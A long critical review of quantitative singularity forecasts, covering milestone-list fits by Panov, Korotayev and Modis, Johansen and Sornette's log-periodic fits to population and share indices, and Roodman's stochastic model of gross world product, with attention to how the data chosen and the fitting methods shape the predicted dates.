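Panov compiled his own list of milestones, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. Its last interval ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to this list and got a critical time of 2027, with 99.91% of the variation explained. In both fits, the number of milestones per year becomes infinite, rather than population or output. Korotayev doesn't expect this to happen and interprets the date as a turning point after which global evolution will slow down.

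Both "exponential" and "hyperbolic" can describe this series, depending on the horizontal axis. Modis plotted change against the number of the milestone, and in his exponential fit each milestone brought about 2.1 times as much change as the last. Each interval is then shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many intervals fit into a finite time. Modis (2012) later found, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, that the intervals in his fit would shrink to zero in about 2023. Korotayev's fit to essentially the same milestones reaches that point six years later.

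A third date comes from economic history. In a note added to their 2001 paper, Johansen and Sornette report that Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou had studied fourteen crises in the successive leading economies of Western civilisation. The crises run from the Neolithic, dated to 6500 BCE, through Egypt, Greece, Rome and Britain to the United States in 1975. Nottale and his colleagues fitted a log-periodic law, in which the time left until a critical date shrinks by a constant ratio from one crisis to the next. They estimated the ratio at 1.32 ± 0.018 and the critical date at 2080 ± 30 years.

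Johansen and Sornette found it striking that a separate set of data gave a date compatible with their own 2052 ± 10. The agreement is loose, because a range from 2050 to 2110 would fit many forecasts. The crises are also less regular than the small uncertainty in the ratio suggests. The time left until 2080 shrinks about 82-fold between the first crisis and the last, which would take sixteen steps at a ratio of 1.32. Fourteen crises have only thirteen intervals between them, so the fit seems to leave some steps without a crisis. The last five crises, from 1775 to 1975, came 55, 50, 55 and 40 years apart, with little acceleration in two centuries.

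### Measuring back from the present

People remember and record recent events in more detail than distant ones. A list of important events will therefore grow denser towards the year somebody compiles it, even if important events have always happened at the same rate.

Suppose equally important events happen every ten years, with no acceleration. A historian remembers fewer of them the further back she looks, and lists those that happened 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years before she writes. The table shows her list if she writes in 1000 and if she writes in 2000.

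| Years before writing | Event, if she writes in 1000 | Event, if she writes in 2000 | Years to the next listed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 360 | 1360 | 320 |
| 320 | 680 | 1680 | 160 |
| 160 | 840 | 1840 | 80 |
| 80 | 920 | 1920 | 40 |
| 40 | 960 | 1960 | 20 |
| 20 | 980 | 1980 | 10 |
| 10 | 990 | 1990 | – |

Each interval is half the event's age, so both lists give a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Fitting a hyperbola gives 2/(1000 − t) events per year for the first list and 2/(2000 − t) for the second. Both are almost the same as Korotayev's formula, except that the critical time is the year of writing. Every event on both lists happened, but the acceleration comes entirely from which events the historian remembers.

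Modis himself conceded, in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, that fading memory alone could explain the pattern in his milestones. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet". Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was.

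The raw lists show how much the spacing of milestones depends on who compiled them. As Modis transcribes them, the Britannica list ends with an entry for "Present" and one from the University of Arizona ends with "Us", so both lead up to the present by construction. Sagan's entries for the period from 4,800 to 500 years ago are about 475 years apart, with no acceleration, because one second on his calendar represents 475 years.

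An excellent fit doesn't answer the objection. The interval between an event and the next one can't be longer than the event's age, and in a list of about thirty events over ten billion years it will usually be a sizeable fraction of that age. On a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten, such points inevitably lie close to a diagonal line.

Fading memory doesn't fully explain the dates, because Korotayev's critical times fall more than a quarter of a century after 2000. But the extra years depend on a few recent intervals. In the formula for Modis's milestones, the time from each milestone to the critical time is 2.054 times the interval to the next milestone. Taken alone, the interval from the Industrial Revolution in 1775 to the milestone of 1900 implies 2032, the one from 1900 to 1950 implies 2003, and the one from 1950 to 1995 implies 2042. Choosing a different event to represent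 the late twentieth century would move the last date by decades.

Surely more changed during the twentieth century than during any century of the Stone Age. But a list of milestones is a poor way to measure this acceleration, because its compiler decides what to count. Population and output are better in this respect, although their early values are also uncertain.

### How independent are the lists?

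Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by arguing that different people's lists of milestones show the same acceleration. Only twelve of his fifteen lists are independent. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) explains that he compiled one himself under the influence of the others. Another came from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis supplied. Kurzweil also counted as a list the average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others.

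Modis also assigned exact years to the events in the lists from Sagan and the American Museum of Natural History. Many of the other lists cover only part of the record, such as the early universe or the history of life. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century, and Modis says he added his partly to fill this gap. The milestones of 1900, 1950 and 1995, which have the greatest effect on the critical time, are therefore largely his choices.

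Panov's list is a much better test. Korotayev checked with Modis, who worked in Geneva, and Panov, who worked in Moscow, and found that neither had known of the other's work. Their reference lists share no sources. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists and published in Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life four billion years ago, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, few of which match closely.

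This is good evidence that neither author copied the other or tuned his list to a particular curve. It is much weaker evidence that the acceleration is real, because both men looked back from about 2000. In the constructed example, a second historian writing in 2000 might list events from 30, 60, 120, 240 and 480 years earlier and get exactly the same formula as the first historian, even though their lists share no events. Russian and Western scholars also divide the past into similar periods, which get shorter towards the present partly because more evidence survives from recent times.

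Korotayev adds that von Foerster's population equation has almost the same critical time (2026.87) and exponent. Population counts don't depend on judgments of importance, so this comparison avoids the problem of memory. But it can't confirm that the acceleration will last until 2027, since population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s.

Comparing lists compiled in different centuries would be a sharper test of whether the acceleration is real or appears because people remember recent events better. If it is real, lists from 1800 and 2000 should give roughly the same critical time. Otherwise, the later list should give a later one.

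### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks the acceleration was real but has ended. He expects complexity to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. Growth on such a curve is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains, so the rate of change is highest halfway up and then falls. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same milestones can represent either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity, here meaning an infinite rate of change.

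Modis's 2002 logistic fit put the peak at around 1990. It matched the data slightly better than the exponential fit, with a chi-square of 20.2 on 24 degrees of freedom against 28.3 on 25, but both curves are compatible with the milestones. Modis later wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

The curves differ far more in their forecasts. In the 2012 version, the exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic fit predicted the next ones in 2033 and 2078. Two decades after his original forecast, Modis reported in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential fit's three milestones had appeared. This counts against the exponential, but Modis himself judged what qualified as a milestone, and somebody more sympathetic to Kurzweil could have nominated the smartphone or the revival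 of neural networks.

S-curves can also mislead, because the early part of the curve gives little indication of where it will level off. Modis fitted one to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of nine billion. When he fitted another to population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also expected Internet use to level off at 72% of the population in the United States and 67% in the European Union, but about nine in ten people in both places now use it.

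His forecast for milestones has also changed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, years earlier than the logistic fit predicted, and puts the next at around 2050 to 2052. He used 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and now finds that complexity peaks at about the present day. Modis (2026) again suggests that the flow of novelty may soon begin to slow. In 2002, he had placed the fastest change at around 1990, so in less than 25 years his estimate of the turning point has become about 35 years later.

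## Johansen and Sornette: 2052 ± 10 from population and markets

Johansen and Sornette used records of world population, economic output and share prices, rather than milestones or data on computers. For each record, they asked whether the curve leads to a mathematical singularity, where the quantity or its growth rate becomes infinite, and when.

### Eight records

The population series consists of 18 United Nations estimates from year 0 to 1998. Population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years from one billion to two billion, 47 years from two billion to four billion, and 39 years from three billion to six billion.

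They used the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world GDP from year 0. The other six records are share indices: the Dow Jones from 1790, the S&P from 1871, and four that begin between 1920 and 1938, covering Latin America, Europe, the world, and EAFE (Europe, Australia and the Far East). The Foundation for the Study of Cycles reconstructed the Dow's values for the years before 1896.

Demographers usually forecast each age group and region separately, then add up the results. Johansen and Sornette defend using totals with a comparison from materials science. The sound of each tiny crack in a material under load does little to predict when the whole piece will break, but the combined sound of all the cracks predicts it much better.

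All eight records curve upwards when plotted on a logarithmic scale against ordinary time, so they grew faster than exponentially. Von Foerster and Kremer found the same for population. For share prices, inflation may explain part of the bend. American consumer prices were lower in 1900 than in 1800, then rose about twentyfold in the twentieth century, which would bend the Dow upwards even if real share prices had grown at a steady rate. Johansen and Sornette report that removing 4% a year makes no qualitative difference, but removing a constant rate can't straighten a curve on this kind of plot. They accept that changes in inflation make the corrected figures unreliable.

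### Straight lines with a chosen date

When Johansen and Sornette used a computer to search for the best critical time, t_c, they found many solutions whose errors differed by at most a few percent, which they considered too little to matter. They therefore chose t_c themselves, using 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for the other records. They then plotted each record against the years left until t_c, with both axes logarithmic, and checked whether the points fell on a straight line.

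The lines fit reasonably well. With t_c at 2050, the slope z is −0.77 for the Dow, −1.25 for the S&P, and between −1.00 and −1.05 for the other four indices. A later t_c makes every slope steeper; for the European index, z goes from −0.89 at 2040 to −1.20 at 2060. The records are compatible with a singularity around mid-century, but the plots can't identify the date. Johansen and Sornette did not test world GDP in any other way, so their claim that the economy shares population's critical time depends on share prices.

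The formula for GDP and the indices also differs from the one for population, because Johansen and Sornette took logarithms of the economic data before fitting the power law:

population: N = k(t_c − t)^z

GDP and indices: ln Y = k(t_c − t)^z

If z is −1, population doubles each time the number of years left before the singularity halves. Over the same interval, an index is squared, so it goes from 100 to 10,000 and then, at the next halving, to 100 million.

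This makes the slopes hard to interpret, because the level of a share index is arbitrary. Multiplying every value by ten leaves the percentage changes the same but adds 2.3 to every logarithm, which changes z. Johansen and Sornette point out that the indices' slopes are close to the −1 of Kremer's model. But Kremer's exponent applies to population itself, and theirs applies to the logarithm of a share price, so the match is not evidence for his mechanism.

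### A free fit: 2067 to 2078

In the next stage, Johansen and Sornette added a constant to the power law and let the fit determine t_c:

N = a + b(t_c − t)^z

This fit gives 2078 for population, with z = −1.9, which corresponds to a scale elasticity B of about 0.53, roughly half of von Foerster's value. It gives 2068 for the logarithm of the Dow, with z = −0.27, and 2067 for the logarithm of the S&P, with z = −1.3. The other indices fluctuated too much to give a reliable date from the number of points available.

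All three dates are later than 2062, the end of the range that Johansen and Sornette finally published. They considered simple power laws unreliable for locating t_c in such noisy data. They get the earlier date of 2052 only when they add waves to the curve.

### Waves that speed up

A log-periodic oscillation is a wave around the trend whose cycles get shorter by a constant ratio as t_c approaches. It comes from giving the power law a complex exponent, β + iω, where i is the square root of −1. The real part of (t_c − t)^(β + iω) is (t_c − t)^β·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t)], so the imaginary part of the exponent produces a cosine. The full formula is

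N = a + b(t_c − t)^β + c(t_c − t)^β·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ]

where φ sets the starting point of the wave. The cosine completes a cycle whenever the time left shrinks by the factor λ = exp(2π/ω).

In the best fit to population, t_c is 2056, β is −1.4 and ω is 6.3, so λ is about 2.7. If the first cycle starts in year 0, it ends in about 1295, the second in about 1775, the third in about 1950 and the fourth in about 2017. The waves are about 8% as large as the trend.

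Sornette first worked with this pattern in the early 1990s while studying how the composite pressure tanks of the European Ariane rockets fail. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen explain that a pure power law keeps its shape when time is stretched by any factor, while a log-periodic curve does so only for λ and its powers. Such a curve can arise when a process repeats at ever smaller scales, like cracks that join into larger cracks. A patented method based on the pattern became a routine check on the tanks. Engineers can test many tanks, but there is only one history of world population. Sornette and Johansen also concede that log-periodic waves occur in many systems far from a critical point.

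Adding the waves cuts the typical error of the population fit from 0.111 to 0.030 billion people, a large improvement even for three more constants. But the formula now has seven constants for 18 estimates, and the whole first cycle depends on three of those estimates, for the years 0, 1000 and 1250. Johansen and Sornette argue that a, b and c are not free, because the computer calculates them once it has set the other constants. But it calculates them from the same 18 estimates, so they give the curve just as much freedom to fit. The historical figures are also not independent measurements. Johansen and Sornette note that demographers produced them with statistical models, which could themselves create smooth waves.

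The fit also found a second solution, with t_c at 2079. Johansen and Sornette do not report how much worse it is.

### Where the ± 10 comes from

Johansen and Sornette tested how robust the date was by repeating the fit seven times, each time removing a few estimates from either end or adding one.

| Years covered | Estimates | t_c | β | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 | 18 | 2056 | −1.39 | 6.3 |
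| 1000–1998 | 17 | 2053 | −1.35 | 6.2 |
| 1250–1998 | 16 | 2059 | −1.45 | 6.5 |
| 1500–1998 | 15 | 2058 | −1.43 | 6.5 |
| 0–October 1999 | 19 | 2062 | −1.46 | 6.5 |
| 0–1990 | 17 | 2043 | −1.24 | 5.8 |
| 0–1980 | 16 | 2043 | −1.25 | 5.5 |
| 0–1970 | 15 | 2034 | −1.20 | 4.9 |

Johansen and Sornette left out the last fit because it disagreed with the others. The remaining seven give dates from 2043 to 2062, and 2052 ± 10 is about the midpoint of that range, plus or minus half its width. Including the eighth fit would change the estimate to 2048 ± 14.

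The ± 10 is therefore not a statistical confidence interval, which would measure how far errors in the population estimates and chance events in history might have shifted the date. These eight data sets share nearly all their estimates, and so nearly all their errors. The range also excludes the solution at 2079 and the simple power law's date of 2078.

Removing the early estimates barely changes the critical time, as expected from the years-left rule, but the recent estimates affect it strongly. Adding the single estimate that population would reach six billion in October 1999 delays it by six years. The same method would have given 2034 if used in 1970, and by late 1999 it gave 2062. In every row, t_c falls between 53 and 64 years after the last estimate.

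### The Dow: 2053 and four other dates

For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette had about 2,500 monthly values and used a longer formula. Its trend is

ln I = a + b(t_c − t)^β / √(1 + [(t_c − t)/τ]^(2β))

where I is the index. When the time left is much longer than τ, the fraction hardly changes and the trend is nearly flat. The acceleration begins as the time left approaches τ, which is 171 years in the best fit. A cosine again adds the waves, and a further constant, Δω, lets their frequency drift. That makes nine constants in all.

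Johansen and Sornette kept only five of the many solutions the computer found. They required β to be between 0.2 and 0.7 and ω between 4.5 and 9, the values they expected from their earlier work on stock-market crashes. They also required τ to be at least a third of the time from 1790 to t_c, and no longer than that whole period.

| t_c | β | ω | τ (years) | Typical error in ln I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
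| 2053 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 171 | 0.23582 |
| 2046 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 240 | 0.23584 |
| 2067 | 0.42 | 6.8 | 122 | 0.23644 |
| 2009 | 0.61 | 5.5 | 188 | 0.27459 |
| 2007 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 206 | 0.27461 |

Johansen and Sornette chose 2053 because that fit has the smallest error and the most typical parameters. Its error is less than 0.01% smaller than that of the 2046 fit and about 0.3% smaller than that of the 2067 fit. Earlier in the paper, they treated differences of a few percent as meaningless. By that standard, the three dates fit the Dow data equally well, and the data are consistent with any date from 2046 to 2067.

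Johansen and Sornette see support in the close agreement between the Dow and population on both the date (2053 and 2056) and ω (6.5 and 6.3). The agreement on ω is much weaker than it looks, because the frequency in the Dow fit drifts and gets close to 6.5 only in the last two years or so before 2053, for which there were no data. The frequency at any moment is ω + Δω·r/(1 + r), where r = [(t_c − t)/τ]^(2β). With the published Δω of −58, this comes to −27 in 1790 and −10 in 1999 (the minus sign only reverses the direction of the wave).

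The Dow formula also has a different kind of singularity from the population formula, in which the number of people becomes infinite. Because β is positive, the term containing t_c shrinks to zero at the critical time. The index then reaches a finite value, about 80 billion points with the published constants, while its growth rate becomes infinite.

The Dow fit also gave nearer-term forecasts that can already be checked. The index stood at around 11,000 at the start of 2000, and the formula predicted 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. Johansen and Sornette remarked that this was not far from the claims of some popular investment books of the time, such as *Dow 36,000*. They warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

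The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. finanzen.at's *Börse New York* (2026) gives a close of 50,761 on 4 December 2026 and a high for the year of 54,744, a little over half the forecast. The index has grown by just under 6% a year since the start of 2000. It would have needed about 16% a year to get from 40,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2026. The first forecast was only a few years early, but growth did not then accelerate as predicted, and the 2053 date depends on that acceleration.

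### The dispute over log-periodic fitting

Most debate about these methods concerns stock-market crashes, where Sornette and others have fitted the same formulas to periods of a few years. The objections also apply to the 2052 estimate because the mathematics is the same.

One objection is that the formulas can fit almost anything. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, cite a 1999 paper by Laloux and colleagues that warned of severe over-fitting, meaning that a formula matches chance variations in its data. Laloux and colleagues noted that a log-periodic pattern is sometimes followed by a gentle decline or a further rise instead of a crash. Of two predictions published before the expected date, one came true. Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, fitted the nine-constant formula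 to the S&P 500 before several large falls and found that it fitted equally well before a dip of less than 1% in 1985.

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette acknowledged in *Crashes as Critical Points* that noisy data and many parameters produce many competing solutions. Their remedy is to search widely and keep only solutions with sensible parameter values. Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, objected that finding similar values of ω across crashes proves little if the analyst has already discarded solutions with other values. The same objection applies to the limits on the Dow fit.

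Those limits have also changed over time. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) requires the exponent to lie between 0 and 1, because a negative exponent would send prices to infinity. That rule would disqualify every share-price fit in the first two stages of the 2001 paper and leave only the final Dow fit. According to *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, Johansen later criticised Sornette's group for dropping the upper limit in another study.

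Researchers also dispute whether the waves are real. Feigenbaum examined daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987, because a series in which each value builds on the last can easily seem to follow a curve by chance. The log-periodic term was statistically significant for 1980 to September 1987, but not when he left out the final year. Sornette and Johansen replied that it was naive to study a critical point after removing the 15% of the data closest to it. This is a reasonable defence of the 1987 fit, but it undermines the one for 2053, because the Dow data ended in 1999, with 20% of the time from 1790 to 2053 still to come.

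Johansen and Sornette also checked the population fit by subtracting the fitted trend and measuring the frequencies in the residuals, where they found a peak near the fitted ω. But this check uses the t_c and the trend from the same fit. Feigenbaum pointed out, about the same procedure in their work on crashes, that it would be very surprising not to find the peak.

The most serious problem for a forecast is that t_c is among the quantities these fits determine worst. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) showed this in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, using Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. Small changes to some combinations of constants ruined the fit, but t_c could change a lot with little effect if the phase and frequency of the waves changed with it. They then created 1,000 artificial price series from a log-periodic formula with a known t_c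 and realistic noise. The average estimate was accurate about 60 trading days before the crash, but the standard deviation for a single series was about half the time left, so the 95% range ran from the day of the forecast to twice the true distance.

Sornette and colleagues accept that the problem is real but think a better search solves it. In their own test, with 240 days of artificial data and a true t_c on day 300, the estimates averaged day 296 with a standard deviation of 20 days, a third of the 60 days remaining. They also recommend fitting many different time windows, much as the 2001 paper did with its eight data sets. Brée and colleagues reply that the estimates vary from window to window because t_c is badly determined, and that this variation may not match the true uncertainty.

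If the same ratios held for population, the standard deviation for the 58 years between 1998 and 2056 would be about 20 years on Sornette's test and 29 on Brée's. The comparison is rough, because population is much smoother than share prices but has far fewer data points. Both tests also assume that the log-periodic formula is correct. Even so, ± 10 appears too narrow by a factor of two or more.

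### How several quantities can blow up together

Johansen and Sornette also wanted to explain why population and the economy should have the same critical time. They adapted a standard growth model in which a society divides its workers and capital between producing goods and doing research. With a fixed number of workers, technology A and capital K follow

dA/dt = c₁·A^θ·K^β

dK/dt = c₂·A^(1−α)·K^α

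where α is between 0 and 1, and β now measures how much capital helps research. If capital stayed constant, technology would become infinite at a finite date only if θ were above 1. If technology stayed constant, capital could never do so. When both can grow, the condition is only that θ + β is above 1.

With α = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology or capital alone would grow more slowly than an exponential. Together, technology grows as (t_c − t)^−6 and capital as (t_c − t)^−4, so both become infinite at t_c. Better technology produces more goods, society invests part of them in research, and the research improves technology again.

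They then brought back population, with Kremer's assumption that output per person stays at subsistence and the further simplification that capital grows in step with the number of people. Population now grows at a rate proportional to A^(1−α), and more people do more research. With constant technology, population would grow exponentially. With constant population and θ below 1, technology would grow more slowly than that. Joined together they reach infinity at the same date. (Technology grows as the power −1/(1−α) of the time left. The paper's exponent for population lacks a factor of 1/(1−α), without which it doesn't reproduce Kremer's result.)

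This shows that a singularity can occur without any single quantity accelerating by itself, and it is a good reason to expect the dates to coincide if there is a singularity at all. But Johansen and Sornette did not estimate θ, β or α from data, so it remains open whether the real economy meets the condition. The model with population also requires income to stay at subsistence, which had long stopped being true when they wrote.

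### A change of regime

Johansen and Sornette use "change of regime" to mean the end of one kind of growth and the start of another. They compare it to a phase transition, such as the point where a heated magnet loses its magnetism. At that point, some quantities become infinite in the equations but only very large in a real magnet. They explain the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as the rounding-off that any real system shows near such a point, and think the transition may already have begun.

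Johansen and Sornette argue that no new invention can prevent the singularity, because inventions are part of the feedback that creates it. A way to mine the ocean floor, for example, would add to the acceleration but could not remove its limit.

The equations do not determine what happens after the singularity, and Johansen and Sornette call their scenarios guesses. In the worst, environmental damage causes a severe recession and the rich retreat behind fortifications. In a better one, industry adapts to ecological limits. They saw early signs of this in the 1990s, when wind power grew by 26% a year while coal and oil grew by less than 2%. People might also come to value knowledge and art above material goods, since any number of people can share an idea without using it up. Or humans might settle other planets and, after a pause, begin a new acceleration towards another singularity, probably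 centuries away.

These outcomes range from collapse to expansion into space, and the transition may have started decades before the critical time. Johansen and Sornette do not name a measurement that would show in 2062 that the change of regime had not happened.

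## Roodman: a median of 2047 from 12,000 years of world output

Like Johansen and Sornette, Roodman starts from a hyperbola, but he adds random shocks to the equation, so it gives probabilities for a range of dates. He dates the moment when GWP becomes infinite in his model. He wrote the paper in 2020, while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026.

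Roodman starts from a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew between an inside view of a question, which relies on the details of the case, and an outside view, which relies on how often similar things have happened before. They found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view to an inside one.

The inside view suggests that the world economy will grow by 2.5% a year or less during this century. Population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019. Income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman wanted an outside view to compare with this, based on how the growth rate has changed with the size of the economy since 10,000 BCE. He does not claim that it should replace the inside view.

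### Shocks that change what follows

Most earlier writers fitted their curves by least squares, choosing the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. This method treats each gap as an isolated error, so it does not account for how a shock affects later growth.

The hyperbola in the earlier example starts at 100, reaches 500 after 40 years and becomes infinite after 50. If a lucky invention raises the starting value to 110, the quantity reaches 917 after 40 years and becomes infinite after 45. If an epidemic cuts the starting value to 90, the quantity reaches only 321 after 40 years and becomes infinite after 56. The two shocks are the same size, but the good one adds 417 by year 40 while the bad one subtracts 179. The distribution of possible outcomes therefore has a long upper tail, which the errors in a least-squares fit usually lack.

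Kremer's interval-by-interval method avoids part of the problem, but Roodman objects that it is inconsistent when the observations are unevenly spaced. If Kremer's equation, with its random error, is exactly right for five-year intervals, then two such intervals in a row give a different distribution for ten-year growth than the equation gives when applied directly to ten years. The gaps between observations in Roodman's data range from nine to 5,000 years, so he needed an equation that works for intervals of any length.

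### The diffusion equation

His solution is a stochastic diffusion, an equation in which random shocks push a quantity at every instant while it follows a trend:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and dt is an extremely short period of time.

The term s·Y^(1+B) represents reinvestment. Society puts part of its output back into whatever makes it productive, and when the scale elasticity B is above zero, a larger economy gets a higher percentage return. On its own, this term gives the hyperbolic equation that von Foerster used for population.

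If δ is negative, the term δ·Y represents depreciation. The economy loses a constant percentage of its productive capacity each year as tools wear out and people forget what they knew. Without shocks, the model then has a threshold at Y = (−δ/s)^(1/B). Output shrinks towards zero if it starts below this threshold and reaches infinity at a finite date if it starts above it.

The last term adds the shocks. W is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance equals the time elapsed, and σ sets the size of its effect. Because the variance adds up over time, the same equation holds for a day or a millennium. A run of good or bad luck can now push an economy across the threshold in either direction.

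To solve the equation, Roodman replaces Y with X = Y^−B. This is the quantity that falls in a straight line to zero when a hyperbola has no shocks. With shocks, it follows

dX = [−δ·B·X − s·B + σ²·B·(B+1)/2]·dt − σ·B·√X·dW

The σ² term appears because X is a curved function of Y, so the ups and downs in Y do not quite cancel out in X. The mathematician William Feller solved an equation of this form in 1951, and economists later used it to model interest rates. Few stochastic equations have a formula like his, which gives the probability of every value of X at any later date. Converting X back into Y gives the corresponding probabilities for GWP.

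When GWP becomes infinite, X reaches zero. Feller's equation allows a path that reaches zero either to stay there permanently, which means an explosion, or to bounce straight back. Roodman tried both versions, and the one that allows explosions fitted better for every series.

The substitution works only if the shocks have exactly the form above, in which B controls the noise as well as the trend. Roodman warns that this assumption may misrepresent how much randomness there has been in economic history.

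### Fitting the constants

The series begins with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. Roodman assumes that each produced $400 a year in 1990 prices, a subsistence income, which makes gross world product $1.6 billion. The series ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. The early population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

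Few estimates of income exist for the years before 1500, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. The reliability of such early figures affects all long-run growth models.

Roodman fitted the four constants by maximum likelihood. For any set of constants, the formula gives the probability of each observation given the one before it. The product of these probabilities measures how well the constants explain the whole series, and Roodman chose the constants that maximized it. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the newest because they are so uncertain.

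Roodman's preferred fit uses one figure per decade after 1950, plus 2019, although annual figures exist from 1950. The annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, and he thought these would push the estimate of B down.

To test the method, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from his equation with B set to 0.552. He sampled each at 36 dates, spaced like the real data, and estimated B from each sample by maximum likelihood and by least squares. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and were right on average. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were too high by 0.019 on average.

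Roodman points out that theory guarantees maximum likelihood will outperform least squares when the model is correct. The test measures how much precision least squares would lose if history followed his equation, but it can't establish whether history follows that equation.

### A median of 2047

The preferred fit gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.6 times as fast. This B is about half of von Foerster's value for population and close to the 0.5 in Korotayev's curve for world output.

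Estimated depreciation is about 0.003% a year. Roodman considers this rate implausibly low for machinery or skills but reasonable if ideas are the productive stock that matters in the long run.

He then ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE many times, with different random shocks each time. The median date of explosion is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's essay explaining the paper in plainer language, shows 20 of these simulated histories. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations. Some of this agreement is automatic, because Roodman had fitted the constants to the same series.

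Starting from the actual GWP of 2019 greatly narrows the possibilities. The median explosion date becomes 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If GWP follows a simple hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047, it reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

The ± 16 years comes from the standard error of the median, 8.1 years, so it measures how precisely the data determine the constants, not the range of dates on which the explosion might happen. Random shocks create a separate spread in those dates. With the constants at their best estimates, the paper's formula gives a 95% range of about 2038 to 2062 for the explosion. Uncertainty about the constants widens this range.

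The model also gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that there is never an explosion after 2019. To avoid one, the economy would have to shrink until depreciation outweighed reinvestment, at an output of about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of GWP in 2019.

The exact figure means very little, because its standard error is nearly fifty times the estimate and it depends on a depreciation rate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With no depreciation, every path would eventually explode.

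More importantly, the probability applies only if the equation is right. In a footnote to the essay, Roodman explains that his simulations account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the constants, but not for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. Somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that the equation no longer describes the world economy can get at most a 70% chance of an explosion from the model, and would need other grounds for a higher figure.

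The fitted constants are one reason for doubt, because they imply that a typical year's shock was about 0.5% of GWP in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. In Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has always been between −0.7% and 7.3%, so the model greatly exaggerates the randomness of the modern economy. Roodman warned about this kind of error when he tied the noise to B.

### Other starting dates and other series

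The table shows how the median date depends on the data. The standard errors are in years, and Roodman does not report them for the checks in the middle rows. In the last three rows, population or income per person becomes infinite, instead of GWP.

| Data | B | Median date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
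| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Preferred series with lower ancient values | 0.49 | 2050 | – |
| Preferred series with higher ancient values | 0.62 | 2043 | – |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | – |
| De Long's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | – |
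| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the date. When Roodman multiplied or divided the GWP of 10,000 BCE by about 2.7 and changed later values by progressively smaller factors, the median moved by three or four years. This fits the years-left rule, under which ancient data affect the date only through B.

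The choice of recent data matters much more. Using annual figures after 1950 delays the median by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, well outside the ± 16 years. Roodman prefers the figures by decade, which leave out most of the annual data. His reason is sensible, but he calls the preference mild.

The median also depends on the data used. If the data stop in 2000, it is 2031, so nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years. De Long's series, which estimates ancient incomes differently, gives 2022, a year that passed without an explosion in output.

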